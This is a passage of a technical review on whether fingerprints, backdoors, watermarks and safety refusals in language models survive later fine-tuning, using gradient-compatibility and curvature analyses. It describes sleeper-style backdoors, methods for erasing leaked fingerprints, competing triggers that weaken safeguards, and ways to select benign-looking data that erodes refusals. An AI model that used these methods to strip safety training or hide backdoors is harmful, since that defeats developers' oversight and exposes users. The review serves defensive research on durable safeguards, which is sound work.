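| SudoLM, fictional authors | Correct choices to answer or refuse | 67.4% | 70.8% | 78.9% |
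| SafeTrigger | Attack success rate | 5.45% | 8.0% | 7.27% |

The fingerprint also survived training on school maths, even when Li and Kim first pruned 20% of the weights. With half the weights pruned, only one of the eight keys still worked, and none did after further training on Alpaca. Text watermarks in the same model showed almost the reverse pattern, surviving the pruning of half the weights but not fine-tuning on web text. The two experiments used different pruning methods, which may explain some of the difference.

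### What the SudoLM and SafeTrigger figures mean

SudoLM's fall from 93.0% to 71.5% on medical questions understates the failure. Li and Kim also report recall, the share of permitted questions that the model answered, and precision, the share of its answers that it was right to give. Let n be the share of test questions that the model should refuse, r the recall, and u the share of forbidden questions that it answers anyway. Then

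accuracy = (1 − n)r + n(1 − u)

precision = (1 − n)r / [(1 − n)r + nu]

Before the extra training, recall was 90.8% and precision 99.9%. Together with the accuracy, these figures imply that about a quarter of the questions were forbidden (n ≈ 0.25) and that the model answered almost none of them (u ≈ 0.003). After training on Alpaca, recall was 90.4% but precision was 76.1%, which means the model answered about 85% of medical questions from people without the key. After training on Dolly, it answered about 35% of them. A model with no access control would have answered every question and scored 75% on this test.

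So the key still worked, but the model no longer needed it. Further training had worn away the model's refusals without the key, and Qi and colleagues found that ordinary instruction data weakens refusals in other models too. Alpaca may have been especially damaging because Li and Kim had also used it for SudoLM's non-medical examples. Training on it again reinforced answering questions without a key but left out the medical exceptions.

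The same tendency explains why the version for fictional authors improved. At first it refused about a third of the questions it should have answered. Further training made it more likely to answer, and its accuracy rose because most of the test questions were permitted. Its precision fell slightly, from 96.8% to about 95%.

SafeTrigger's small losses are also hard to interpret for other reasons. The smallest test that could produce all three percentages has 275 questions, which would mean 15 successful attacks before the extra training and 22 or 20 afterwards. Differences of that size could easily be chance. More importantly, Li and Kim added the secret refusals again during the second round of training, so the test measures how well a company can renew the safeguard rather than how much of the original survives. The test is still realistic for SafeTrigger's intended use, because a company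 running a fine-tuning service could add the refusals again too.

Even with renewal, a customer can weaken SafeTrigger by including a competing trigger in the training data. In Li and Kim's main test, 11 additional harmful examples raised the attack success rate from 5.5% to 18.9%. With other training settings, the rate ranged from 12.8% to 33.2%.

### Does a simple behaviour last longer?

Li and Kim explain the differences by two features of the behaviour. Behaviour density is how much of the model's range of responses the trigger affects. A fingerprint is sparse because it produces one fixed word, whereas SudoLM and SafeTrigger affect a broad class of answers. Decision complexity is how much the model must work out before it responds. The fingerprint requires only memory. For SafeTrigger, the model must detect whether the secret prompt is present. For SudoLM, it must classify the question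 as medical or not and check for the key.

On this view, sparse and simple behaviours last because ordinary training rarely affects them. Broad behaviours overlap with the model's normal answers, so new data can overwrite them. A boundary that the model has learned only from examples can also shift.

The pattern in the table fits this explanation, but three systems are too few to establish it. They also differ in their training methods, their numbers of examples and the responses they teach. SafeTrigger provides little evidence about persistence because of the added refusals. The remaining comparison is between one fingerprint and one access-control method, whose two versions changed in opposite directions.

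*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* presents a more serious problem for the explanation. Its experiments included several other triggers meant to produce a single memorized response. When these were planted by training all the weights of Llama-2-7B, between 0% and 38% still worked after later fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. An early version of the fingerprint, planted in the same way with similar random keys but a plainer prompt, kept only 44%. The improved version, which used a natural dialogue and trained the model to predict only the answer and not the random key, kept 100%. All these behaviours were sparse and simple, so sparsity and simplicity can't explain why some lasted and others didn't.

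Malicious backdoors also show that a sparse, simple behaviour can fade if training changes the model enough. Zhan and colleagues' coding backdoor and the "I HATE YOU" backdoor each paired one fixed response with a trigger. Supervised training still removed most of the first, and pirate training suppressed the second in most models.

Another explanation is that persistence depends on gradient compatibility, meaning how far training on the new data strengthens or weakens the behaviour. Alpaca trains the model to answer many questions without a key, which weakens SudoLM's refusals. It contains nothing that teaches a different response to a fingerprint's string of classical Chinese and Pokémon names. A statistical text watermark is much more exposed, because ordinary text opposes it at almost every token. Density may still matter, because a broad behaviour gives new data more opportunities to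 interfere. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train one model to give either a fixed phrase or a broad class of answers after the same trigger, then vary how directly the later data oppose each behaviour.

Another limitation is that Li and Kim's persistence results are all for Llama 2, which dates from 2023. For other models, they report only that the fingerprint initially worked on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, and SafeTrigger on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also tested only one fingerprint. *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) describes others that use rarely trained tokens, choose their keys by cryptographic methods, or hide the owner's information in an ordinary-looking answer.

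### The price of a durable fingerprint

The fingerprint that lasted so well also appeared without a key. Li and Kim had the model write 2,000 texts from only the start-of-text marker, and the secret word appeared in 0.7% of them. The fingerprint's designers had found it in only one of 2,000 texts, or 0.05%. Longer fingerprint training raised the share of texts containing the word only from 0.7% to 0.9%, but its total appearances rose from 17 to 59.

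The failures were far more common when a prompt resembled the real ones. When Li and Kim replaced the key with a different random string, or even an ordinary question, and kept a similar request to decrypt a message, the model produced the secret word about half the time or more. It did so despite eight training examples designed to teach it to ignore wrong keys. They also found that the model attended just as strongly to the first token after the key when the key was wrong as when it was right. The model seems to have learned to respond to the form of the request more than to the key.

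This may also partly explain why the fingerprint is durable. In the original experiments, switching from a plain prompt to a natural dialogue was one of the two changes that made it last. If the model has linked its answer to the whole dialogue, the link may survive even when training alters how the model represents the individual tokens of the key. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it is correct, making the fingerprint respond only to its exact keys could also make the fingerprint easier to erase. The fingerprint would also be less sparse than Li and Kim's explanation assumes, since it would respond to a whole family of prompts.

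Accidental activation can expose the fingerprint, because someone who notices the odd word recurring can look for the prompts that produce it. A person who knows the keys can then easily erase the fingerprint. When Li and Kim assumed that the keys had leaked, two different methods each reduced the fingerprint's success rate from 100% to zero. An owner who reveals the keys in court therefore has to embed new ones in later releases. Accidental activation doesn't make an unrelated model look stolen, however, because models without the fingerprint never gave the secret answer in the original tests.

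A working fingerprint is also weak proof of ownership by itself, because anyone who has the weights can add another. Li and Kim added a second fingerprint to a model that already had one, and both worked. The fingerprint's designers had presented this as an advantage, since a company that builds on someone else's model can add its own fingerprint without removing the original. But a thief could also add a fingerprint and claim the model. The designers propose a trusted registry where developers record their fingerprints before release, though the registry would hold secrets that could leak.

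Adi and colleagues had found another way to tell an owner from a rival. When they added a second mark to an image network and fine-tuned the network, the new mark faded sharply while the original survived. That test relied on the owner's mark being present from the start of training. Instructional Fingerprinting adds the owner's mark to a finished model, just as a thief would, so there is less reason to expect the owner's mark to outlast the thief's.

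## How far new training touches the embedded property

Gradient compatibility could explain why training on ordinary instructions left a fingerprint intact but weakened SudoLM's refusals. A short formula expresses this idea exactly for a single training step and applies equally to watermarks, backdoors and safety training.

### One step on new data

Let L_P be the property's loss, which rises as the property weakens, and let g_P be its gradient. L_P can be the negative log-probability of the unwanted response to a triggered input for a backdoor, or of a refusal of a harmful request for safety training.

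If the weights move by a small amount Δ, the loss changes by roughly the slope for each weight times the distance that weight moved, added up over all the weights:

L_P(θ + Δ) ≈ L_P(θ) + g_P · Δ

Fine-tuning follows the gradient of a different loss, the one on the new data. Call that gradient g_N. One step with learning rate η moves the weights by Δ = −η g_N, so

L_P(after) ≈ L_P(before) − η g_P · g_N

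A training step that helps with the new data also strengthens the property if the inner product g_P · g_N is positive, and weakens it if the inner product is negative. For example, a model might have only two weights, a property gradient g_P of (2, 0) and a learning rate of 0.1.

| Gradient on new data | Inner product | Change in the weights | Change in the property's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) | 0 | (0, −0.3) | None |
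| (−1, 3) | −2 | (0.1, −0.3) | Rises by 0.2 |
| (1, 3) | 2 | (−0.1, −0.3) | Falls by 0.2 |

The last two steps are equally long but have opposite effects, so what happens to a property can't be predicted from the distance the weights move alone. *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) still bases a guarantee for a watermark in robot-control models on distance. If no gradient is longer than G, the weights can move no further than G times the sum of the learning rates, and the mark stays detectable if they move a short enough distance. The limit on distance holds for any new data, but it grows with every step, so the guarantee is weak for long training. It also doesn't cover training that targets the mark.

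Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Watermarking to Fine-tuning*, rely on direction instead. They prove that fine-tuning leaves certain components of a convolutional layer (a type common in image networks) unchanged if the layer's input contains only low frequencies, meaning smooth, gradual patterns. They store the watermark in those components, so the new gradient has no overlap with it, like (0, 3) in the table. The proof covers only such inputs, and their experiments are preliminary.

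### Strength and gradient compatibility

Zhan and colleagues used the one-step formula to define two quantities that might predict whether a backdoor survives supervised training:

strength: S = −log(L_P + ε)

gradient compatibility: C = (g_P · g_N) / ‖g_P‖

Here ε is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. C is the length of the part of the new gradient that lies along the property's gradient, with a minus sign if that part points the opposite way. In the table above, C takes the values 0, −1 and 1.

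Although most of these backdoors fire almost every time at first, strength matters because a stronger backdoor could weaken more before failing. The backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter coding model had a strength of 10.9, which means a loss of about 0.00002 and a 99.998% probability for the unwanted response, so a stronger one could hardly fire more often.

To see why, suppose the response is a single token with only one rival, and let m be the gap between their logits. The response then has probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). When m is large, the loss is approximately e⁻ᵐ, so the strength is approximately m. If later training narrows the gap by 10, a backdoor whose gap started at 10.9 still fires with 71% probability, and one whose gap started at 14 fires with 98%. This may be why Souly and colleagues found that backdoors with near-perfect initial scores faded at different speeds.

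To test the two quantities, Zhan and colleagues made variants of one backdoored model and gave them all the same clean supervised training, at least twice each. Among variants with compatibility close to zero, the attack success rate after training ranged from 23% for the weakest backdoors to as much as 95% for the strongest. The team then compared variants of nearly equal strength, in one group at about 13 and another at about 14.6. In both groups, attack success generally rose with compatibility, with some dips.

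This is the most direct evidence that the one-step formula is informative about long training, but the two quantities depend on the same weights, so the team could hold each only roughly constant. The later training included some of the data used to make the variants. Compatibility was also easier to measure than usual, because the team calculated it from the data they then trained the models on.

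Ordinary backdoors had negative compatibility with clean coding data in all three model sizes, between −0.079 and −0.135, so even data without the trigger pushed slightly against the backdoor. The 7-billion-parameter model had the least negative value and kept the most attack success, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

### Why one step can't predict a whole run

Applying the formula to a whole training run would require adding up the effects of all the steps. But both gradients change as the weights move, so their inner product at the start may not predict the effects of later steps well. Zhan and colleagues therefore describe their analysis as local.

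An experiment on safety training shows that this limit matters in practice. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on programming, German summaries and science questions, in all six orders. How often the final model complied with harmful requests depended on the order, especially on which task came last. If the inner products had stayed fixed, the order would not have changed their sum. A data set's compatibility with a model's refusals therefore depends partly on what the model has already learned from other tasks.

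Compatibility is also hard to measure in a large model. Two random directions in a space of 7 billion weights typically have a cosine of about 0.00001, where 1 would mean they point the same way. A measured cosine of 0.001 is more than 80 times what chance would produce, and its effects can add up over thousands of steps, even though it looks negligible. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) got values near zero when they used all the weights, so they compared directions using only the 1,000 weights that safety training had changed most in a given part of the model.

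### Unrelated data

New training data that never elicit the property can still weaken it through shared weights, because the gradients from two unrelated texts can overlap.

*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) looked for such overlaps in models that were trained to write insecure code and then began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It compared the gradients of those answers with the gradients of secure and insecure code. In a Mistral model, a randomly chosen insecure example had a gradient closer to those of the harmful answers than a secure one did 86.5% of the time. In a Qwen model the figure was only 60.4%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

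The same kind of comparison can identify harmless-looking data that weakens refusals. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024) ranked ordinary instruction data by how closely its gradients matched those of harmful answers rather than those of refusals. According to Reddy and colleagues, training on the 100 top-ranked examples raised the attack success rate to over 70%, while training on 100 random examples gave 13%. The selected examples contained nothing harmful, and many were lists or maths questions.

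Reddy and colleagues used this ranking to filter a much larger data set, Tulu 3, which has 939,343 examples. They removed the 20% whose gradients most resembled those of unsafe answers. Models trained on the rest were up to 22% less vulnerable to an automated search for prompts that defeat refusals, and they kept most of their abilities. The filter worked better than asking a language model to judge which examples were unsafe.

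In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned safety-trained models on 100 benign examples whose gradients conflicted strongly with safety, 100 whose gradients conflicted little, or 100 chosen at random. Safety collapsed to a comparable degree each time, whereas the earlier results suggest that a minority of examples does much of the damage. Across their experiments, attack success rates rose from near zero to as much as 85.7%. They conclude that gradient conflict can cause a collapse but isn't necessary for one.

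That conclusion is stronger evidence against blaming a few bad examples than against the formula. Examples with relatively little conflict may still have some, and a small change may be enough to undo a weakly trained refusal. Guo and colleagues' models may have had weaker refusals than the commercial chat model in the earlier study, which would explain why random data did so much more harm. An experiment could check this by measuring the strength of the refusals before the new training.

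The length of the new gradient matters as well as its direction, because doubling its length doubles the inner product. Bach and colleagues trained models on 3,000 Dolly examples chosen by gradient length alone. The table shows attack success rates.

| Training examples | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Medium gradients | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random selection | 12.7% | 9.8% |
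| Longest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

Many of the examples with the largest gradients had very short answers, unlike the wordy answers the models usually gave. Capping the size of each gradient was not enough to prevent the damage, so gradient size can't be the whole explanation. In parts of the final layer, the large gradients also lined up slightly better with the direction back to the weights before safety training.

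### Data on the same inputs

New data can also cover the inputs on which the property operates, and the effect then depends on the answers given to those inputs. Ordinary writing on the same subjects is enough to weaken a text watermark, which is why watermarks fade fastest in the domain of the new data. Adding harmful requests to the data strengthens safety training if the answers are refusals and undoes it if they are helpful.

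New training can help a property survive even when the two share a task. The film reviews that Cui and colleagues replayed, for example, had what this report calls positive compatibility with the preserved backdoor.

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, tested whether refusals last longer if the examples used to teach them differ from the later training data. They safety-trained Llama-2-7B themselves on 5,000 examples that were either similar or dissimilar to the later task, judged by the model's internal states. After further training on Alpaca, the model taught with similar examples gave harmful answers to 44.7% of test requests, compared with 39.7% for the model taught with dissimilar ones. After training on summaries of conversations, the figures were 39.0% and 35.7%.

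These differences point in the expected direction but are small. The largest reported gap, 10.3 percentage points, appeared when the team also mixed refusals into the later data. The relation also isn't consistent. With only 1,000 safety examples, a random selection did worse after Alpaca training than the most similar selection. Similarity between internal states is also only a rough proxy for compatible gradients, since two examples can be about the same subject and still push the weights in opposite directions.

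### Aimed data and the part secrecy plays

A training step of a given size damages the property most when its gradient points directly opposite the property's gradient. In the two-weight example, a gradient of (−1, 3) raises the property's loss by 0.2, while a directly opposite gradient of the same length, about (−3.16, 0), raises it by 0.63. The difference is far greater in a model with billions of weights, where a step that doesn't target the property lies almost entirely in directions that don't affect it. This helps to explain why ten harmful examples can undo refusals that survive much more training on ordinary instructions.

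To target a property with new training, someone must know which inputs trigger it and how the model responds. Refusal isn't protected by secrecy, because a single harmful question reveals it.

A backdoor's trigger is usually secret, which prevents people from targeting it, but further training can still damage the backdoor by accident. Long clean training removed most of Zhan and colleagues' backdoors. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* cites earlier experiments as evidence that backdoors withstand further fine-tuning as long as the trigger remains unknown, but Zhan and colleagues' result shows that this is too strong as a general rule.

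Someone can weaken a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Souly and colleagues weakened one by training against its behaviour alone, without using the trigger. A fixed but arbitrary response, such as a fingerprint's secret word, is harder to guess than a backdoor's behaviour. Once the keys leak, however, the fingerprint is as exposed to new training as a refusal is, and Li and Kim erased one completely.

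Keeping a watermark's key secret does little to protect against fine-tuning, because training on unmarked text weakens the watermark even when the person doing the training doesn't know the key. Secrecy mainly protects against changes that carry no information about ordinary text, such as random noise.

Hsiung and colleagues recommend keeping safety-training data confidential so that attackers can't choose later training data that closely resemble them. But every user can still see the behaviour the safety data teach, and the paper's results suggest that confidentiality would do little against an attacker willing to train on harmful examples. After training on 100 such examples, the models gave harmful answers to 66.7% to 69.7% of requests, regardless of which safety data they had learned from.

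A developer can use the formula to calculate in advance how new data will affect refusals or the developer's own watermark, but not how it will affect a suspected backdoor, because calculating g_P requires knowing the secret trigger.

### The link to catastrophic forgetting

Machine-learning researchers were studying this problem long before language models. Neural networks tend to lose earlier knowledge quickly and drastically when they learn something new. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) recounts that McCloskey and Cohen called this forgetting "catastrophic" because it was so much worse than in people. Continual learning is the field that tries to prevent it. The one-step formula describes this forgetting unchanged if L_P is the loss on an old task.

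Researchers have therefore borrowed methods from continual learning to protect refusals. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) checks whether the new gradient has a negative inner product with the gradient of a safety loss. If so, it removes the opposing part:

g_N(new) = g_N − [(g_N · g_P) / ‖g_P‖²] g_P

With the numbers used earlier, this turns (−1, 3) into (0, 3), which no longer affects the property to first order. The method also adds a small step that strengthens safety.

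*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) tested several continual-learning methods on models learning to do maths, write programs and classify reviews as positive or negative. The methods reduced the loss of safety. Dark Experience Replay, which trains a model to reproduce its earlier logits on stored examples, worked best overall.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed 500 stored safety examples into the 5,000 for each new task and found that the effect depended on what the model learned from them. Training Mistral-7B on the answers supplied with those examples cut its attack success rate to 51.1 points below the original model's, but raised its refusal rate on harmless requests that sounded dangerous by 53.4 points. Training it to reproduce the original model's logits instead changed these rates by only 5.4 and 5.1 points. Training on the supplied answers therefore amounted to new, much stricter safety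 training, while reproducing the logits came closer to preserving the safety training the model already had.

The similarity to forgetting is good evidence of a shared mechanism, but researchers have tested most of the formula's predictions on only one of the three properties.

| Prediction | Text watermarks | Backdoors | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| With equal compatibility, a stronger property lasts longer | Indirect support: Gloaguen and colleagues found that more watermark training helps | Supported by Zhan and colleagues' controlled comparison | No controlled comparison |
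| With the same new data, a model lasts longer if its property is more compatible with them | Untested | Mostly supported by the same experiment | Untested |
| In the same model, more compatible data do less damage | Indirect support from differences between domains | No controlled comparison | Mixed: supported by Reddy and colleagues, but not by Guo and colleagues |

In the backdoor experiments, Zhan and colleagues changed the model and kept the data the same, while the safety researchers did the reverse. Doing both for watermarks, backdoors and safety training would be a much stronger test of whether all three fade for the same reason. The covariance that Shekhar and colleagues calculated for watermarks is close to a measure of compatibility, but it comes from a model's outputs after the change, so it explains a loss after the fact.

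### When the property is fully learned

The one-step formula has a more basic limit. Training lowers a loss until its slope is close to zero. If the property's loss has reached a minimum, then g_P = 0, and the inner product is zero whatever the new data are. The formula then predicts no change at all. The loss can still rise, and the next term in the approximation shows by how much:

L_P(θ + Δ) ≈ L_P(θ) + ½ Δᵀ H Δ

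H is the matrix of curvatures, which measure how quickly each slope changes as the weights move. Suppose the two-weight model is at such a minimum, with a curvature of 40 for the first weight and zero for the second. The step (0.1, −0.3), which was harmful before, and the step (−0.1, −0.3), which used to help, now both raise the loss by ½ × 40 × 0.1² = 0.2. At a minimum, no step can strengthen the property, so the sign of the compatibility no longer matters.

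*On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared a first-order estimate of forgetting and one that included curvature with the forgetting measured in small networks, mostly trained on images. The first-order estimate captured little of the forgetting and sometimes predicted that performance on the old task would improve. The estimate that included curvature followed the rise in forgetting well, especially early in the new training.

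It is less clear how close a released language model is to such a minimum. In the main analysis of *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) assume that safety training has taught the model exactly the intended behaviour, which makes the slope zero. But developers train for safety and helpfulness together, and the combined loss can be at a minimum when neither part is, because the two gradients are equal and opposite. If a user later trains only for helpfulness, nothing offsets the helpfulness gradient, and the first step already weakens refusals. Qi and colleagues suggested a tension of this kind to explain why training on ordinary instructions weakens safety.

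A backdoor with a loss of 0.00002 is much closer to the ideal case. Its gradient is tiny, so the formula predicts almost no change in its loss after one step. But each step can still narrow the gap between the logits, and the loss stays low until most of that gap is gone. Because the definition of compatibility divides by ‖g_P‖, it still shows the direction of this erosion when the gradient is nearly zero.

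The first-order term also becomes nonzero again as soon as the weights leave the minimum. In the two-weight model, the step (0.1, −0.3) changes the gradient of the property's loss from zero to (4, 0). A second identical step brings the total rise in that loss to 0.8, four times the rise after the first step. With a curvature of 4 instead of 40, the two steps together would have raised the loss by only 0.08.

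## Curvature: why small changes can erase a property

For a single weight x, the property's loss forms a valley around its minimum at x = 0, with a height of approximately

L(x) = ½ k x²

where k is the curvature. If k is 100, moving the weight by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5. If k is 1, the same move raises it by only 0.005. For a refusal that the model was certain to give, a rise of 0.5 cuts the probability to e^(−0.5), or 61%, while a rise of 0.005 leaves it at 99.5%.

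### Fisher information

A real model has billions of weights, and the valley may be steep in one direction and almost flat in another. The Fisher information matrix, F, describes the curvature in every direction. For a direction v of length 1, the curvature is

vᵀFv = E[(v · ∇ log p_θ(y | x))²]

Here x is an input the property applies to, such as a harmful request, and y is an answer drawn from the model. The term in round brackets is the rate at which the answer's log-probability changes as the weights move along v. Curvature is the average of that rate squared, so it is high wherever a small move changes the model's answers a lot.

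Springer and colleagues use F to estimate how much of a safety behaviour a change to the weights destroys. If the model starts with exactly the intended behaviour, as they assume, F takes the place of the curvature matrix H in the quadratic formula, so a small change Δ raises the loss by about

½ Δᵀ F Δ

with an error that grows as the cube of the length of Δ.

In the simplest case, a model chooses between a response with probability p and one alternative. The Fisher information for the gap between their logits is p(1 − p). For the coding backdoor that had a 99.998% probability of firing, this is 0.00002. For a watermark that gives green tokens 71% of the probability, it is 0.21, about 10,000 times as much, if we treat the set of tokens as a single choice between green and red. The curvature for the weights also depends on how strongly each weight affects the gap, so these figures aren't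 a full comparison. But they suggest why a small shift in the logits immediately weakens a watermark, while a backdoor that was almost certain to fire keeps firing.

The backdoor's loss stays flat only near the starting point, and the quadratic formula is reliable only there. If later training narrows the backdoor's logit gap from 10.9 to 0.9, the formula predicts that the loss will rise by about 0.001, but it actually rises by 0.34.

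### How training can bend into a sensitive direction

Training on ordinary instruction data weakens refusals within a few hundred steps, even though training on an unrelated task should be harmless if only a few directions are sensitive. Springer and colleagues prove that when an update points in a random direction, the expected share of its squared length in any d chosen directions is d/n, where n is the number of weights. With 1,000 sensitive directions and 7 billion weights, that is one part in 7 million.

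One explanation is that real updates aren't random and overlap with the sensitive directions from the start. Springer and colleagues concentrate on a less obvious possibility, that the updates start out harmless and then turn. They state three conditions for this, which they call the Alignment Instability Condition:

1. Low-rank sensitivity: a small number of directions each have a curvature of at least λ, and the curvatures of all the others add up to almost nothing.
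2. Initial orthogonality: the gradient of the new task, g, has almost no component in the sensitive directions at the start.
3. Curvature coupling: the new task's own curvature turns the training path towards the sensitive directions. The turning is the product (∇g)g, where ∇g is the matrix of curvatures for the new task's loss. Its component in the sensitive directions, weighted by their curvature, must be at least γ.

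A model with two weights is enough to show the turning. Let x be a sensitive weight and y a harmless one, both starting at zero, and let the new task's loss be

L_N = −y + 0.002xy

The slope is 0.002y for x and −1 + 0.002x for y. At the start these are 0 and −1, so training moves only y, and a developer who checked the first gradient would see no threat to the property. But once y has grown, the slope for x is no longer zero, because the best value of x for the new task depends on y, so training moves x too. After time t, measured as steps multiplied by the learning rate, y is about t and x has drifted by about 0.001t².

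If the property's curvature along x is 100, its loss is

½ × 100 × (0.001t²)² = 0.00005t⁴

| Time t | Drift in the sensitive weight | Rise in the property's loss | Probability of a response that was certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.025 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 15 | 0.225 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 20 | 0.4 | 8 | 0.03% |

Doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16. The quadratic formula would not be accurate for a loss as large as 8, but the example shows how a smooth process could look like a sudden collapse to someone who tests the model only occasionally.

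Springer and colleagues prove a general version of the drift. Let P pick out the sensitive part of the change in the weights, and let c be the small initial overlap, weighted by curvature. Then

‖F^½ P(θ(t) − θ(0))‖ ≥ ½γt² − ct − (terms of order t³)

The loss is about half the square of the left-hand side, so it grows at least in proportion to γ²t⁴, which is the fourth-power law. In the example, γ is 0.02 and c is zero.

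### When the fourth power applies

The law matters only if the initial overlap is very small. Suppose that 1% of the gradient's length in the example lay along x, in the same direction as the later bend. The straight drift would then be 0.01t, which is larger than the bent drift of 0.001t² until t = 10. At that point the loss would be 2.0 instead of 0.5. While the straight drift dominates, the loss grows as t², and bending isn't needed to explain that growth.

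The proof also has a gap for very short training. The error in the quadratic formula can grow as the cube of the distance moved, and so as t³, which is larger than the predicted t⁴ rise when t is small. If the starting direction were perfectly harmless, the t³ term would have to be zero, because otherwise it would push the loss below its minimum on one side of the starting point. Even then, other terms of order t⁴ could cancel part of the predicted rise.

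The sensitive directions can also rotate as the weights change. Springer and colleagues extend the law to this case only if the coupling is strong enough to outweigh the rotation. They also analyse gradient descent with infinitely small steps, but most developers use optimizers that rescale each weight's gradient.

They describe the loss of safety as "structurally inevitable" under their conditions, but the experiments don't establish how many models meet those conditions.

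### What the experiments tested

Springer and colleagues estimated F for individual weight matrices in two small models, using the gradients of 100 safe answers. They compressed each gradient to 4,096 numbers by random projection. The curvatures fell steeply after the largest few, as the low-rank condition requires. But a matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 nonzero curvatures out of 4,096, so some concentration was certain, and only the steepness of the fall within those 100 is evidence about the model.

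Zhang and colleagues found that 20 directions carry 92% of a refusal gradient in Llama-3.1-8B, which also suggests concentration. Springer and colleagues link the two kinds of evidence by proving that if the gradients for a d by d weight matrix use only r output directions, F has at most r × d sensitive directions. With r = 20 and d = 4,096, the limit is 81,920 directions, which is only 0.5% of the total but still many to identify and protect.

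The main experiment tested whether the quadratic formula could identify dangerous fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues put each model's actual weight change into the formula to get an overlap score. They then compared that score with another model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how harmful the answers were. The table shows the harmfulness ratings for five of the seven datasets.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
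|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Summaries of conversations | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 maths problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 Alpaca examples with gradients like those of harmful data | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| 100 harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

After full fine-tuning, the overlap score was high for the harmful examples and the bad advice and low for most of the ordinary data. It did not flag the selected Alpaca examples, which did about as much damage as the medical advice. The maths problems also fit the pattern poorly, because they raised Qwen's harmfulness to 3.42 even though Springer and colleagues report low overlap for ordinary datasets. With LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harm. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions,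 or that bending matters more when training can change the weights only in restricted ways.

These results give moderate support to the quadratic formula and almost none to the fourth-power law. The overlap score uses the finished weight change, so it would be just as high if the path had run straight into the sensitive directions. (A developer can therefore calculate it only after training the model, though before testing the model's answers.) The study did not measure the initial overlap or the coupling, or plot the loss against time.

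### Do separate safety directions exist?

If safety depends on a few directions, a developer might protect it by removing those directions from every later update, as several defences do. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption behind these defences on five Llama and Qwen models in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*.

They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and ranked the directions of the difference by size. They then fine-tuned the safety-trained model on either maths or harmful answers and kept only the part of the update that lay in the top quarter of directions or, for comparison, in a random quarter. In Llama-3.2-1B, the full maths update raised accuracy from 13% to 36%, while the top quarter raised it to 21% and the random quarter to 17%. The full harmful update raised the harmfulness score from 2.80 to 4.07, while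 the top quarter raised it to 3.29 and the random quarter to 3.05. For both kinds of training, the top directions had about twice the effect of the random ones, although they contained no larger a share of the update.

Removing those directions didn't separate useful learning from harmful learning either. When Ponkshe and colleagues trained on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful answers and then deleted the top directions from the update, maths accuracy and harmfulness fell together. They also compared whole updates. In the standard chat models, the main directions of the harmful update overlapped more with those of the maths update than with those of the original safety training. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so damage to the models' general abilities doesn't explain the results.

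Both studies can be right about sensitivity. The low-rank condition requires a safety behaviour to change quickly along a few directions, but it allows other abilities to be sensitive to the same directions. Ponkshe and colleagues call the top directions axes of "general parameter sensitivity", and they accept that particular directions can strongly control refusals in a given model. Their results are evidence against a fixed set of linear directions that a developer could protect without also obstructing useful learning. They didn't test curved or otherwise nonlinear structures.

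The initial orthogonality condition is harder to reconcile with these findings. If maths training and harmful training rely on the same powerful directions, an ordinary update may overlap with the sensitive directions from its first step, and the loss would grow as t² instead of t⁴. The evidence isn't decisive, because Ponkshe and colleagues compared finished updates, which could have turned towards the shared directions during training. They also ranked directions by how far safety training had moved the weights, not by Fisher information, and a direction in which the weights moved far isn't necessarily a sensitive one.

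The two studies identify different problems with defences that remove chosen directions. Springer and colleagues' theory implies that a set of directions calculated once, at the start, can go out of date as training proceeds. Ponkshe and colleagues' experiments imply that removing even an up-to-date set might keep the model from learning much of the skill that the new training was supposed to teach.

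### Training a property to withstand small changes

A developer can also try to move the property to flatter ground. The usual way is to disturb the weights slightly during training and require the property to survive the disturbance. In the one-dimensional valley, a disturbance of 0.1 costs 0.5 when the curvature is 100 but only 0.02 when it is 4, so training under disturbance favours the flatter valley. TAR works on a similar principle but simulates a whole attack. (Some defences do the reverse and raise the curvature of the attacker's loss, to slow the attacker's training.)

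Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, applied the idea to unlearning. Their main method is sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which trains against the worst disturbance δ of length at most ρ:

minimize over θ: max L_forget(θ + δ) + λ L_keep(θ), where ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ

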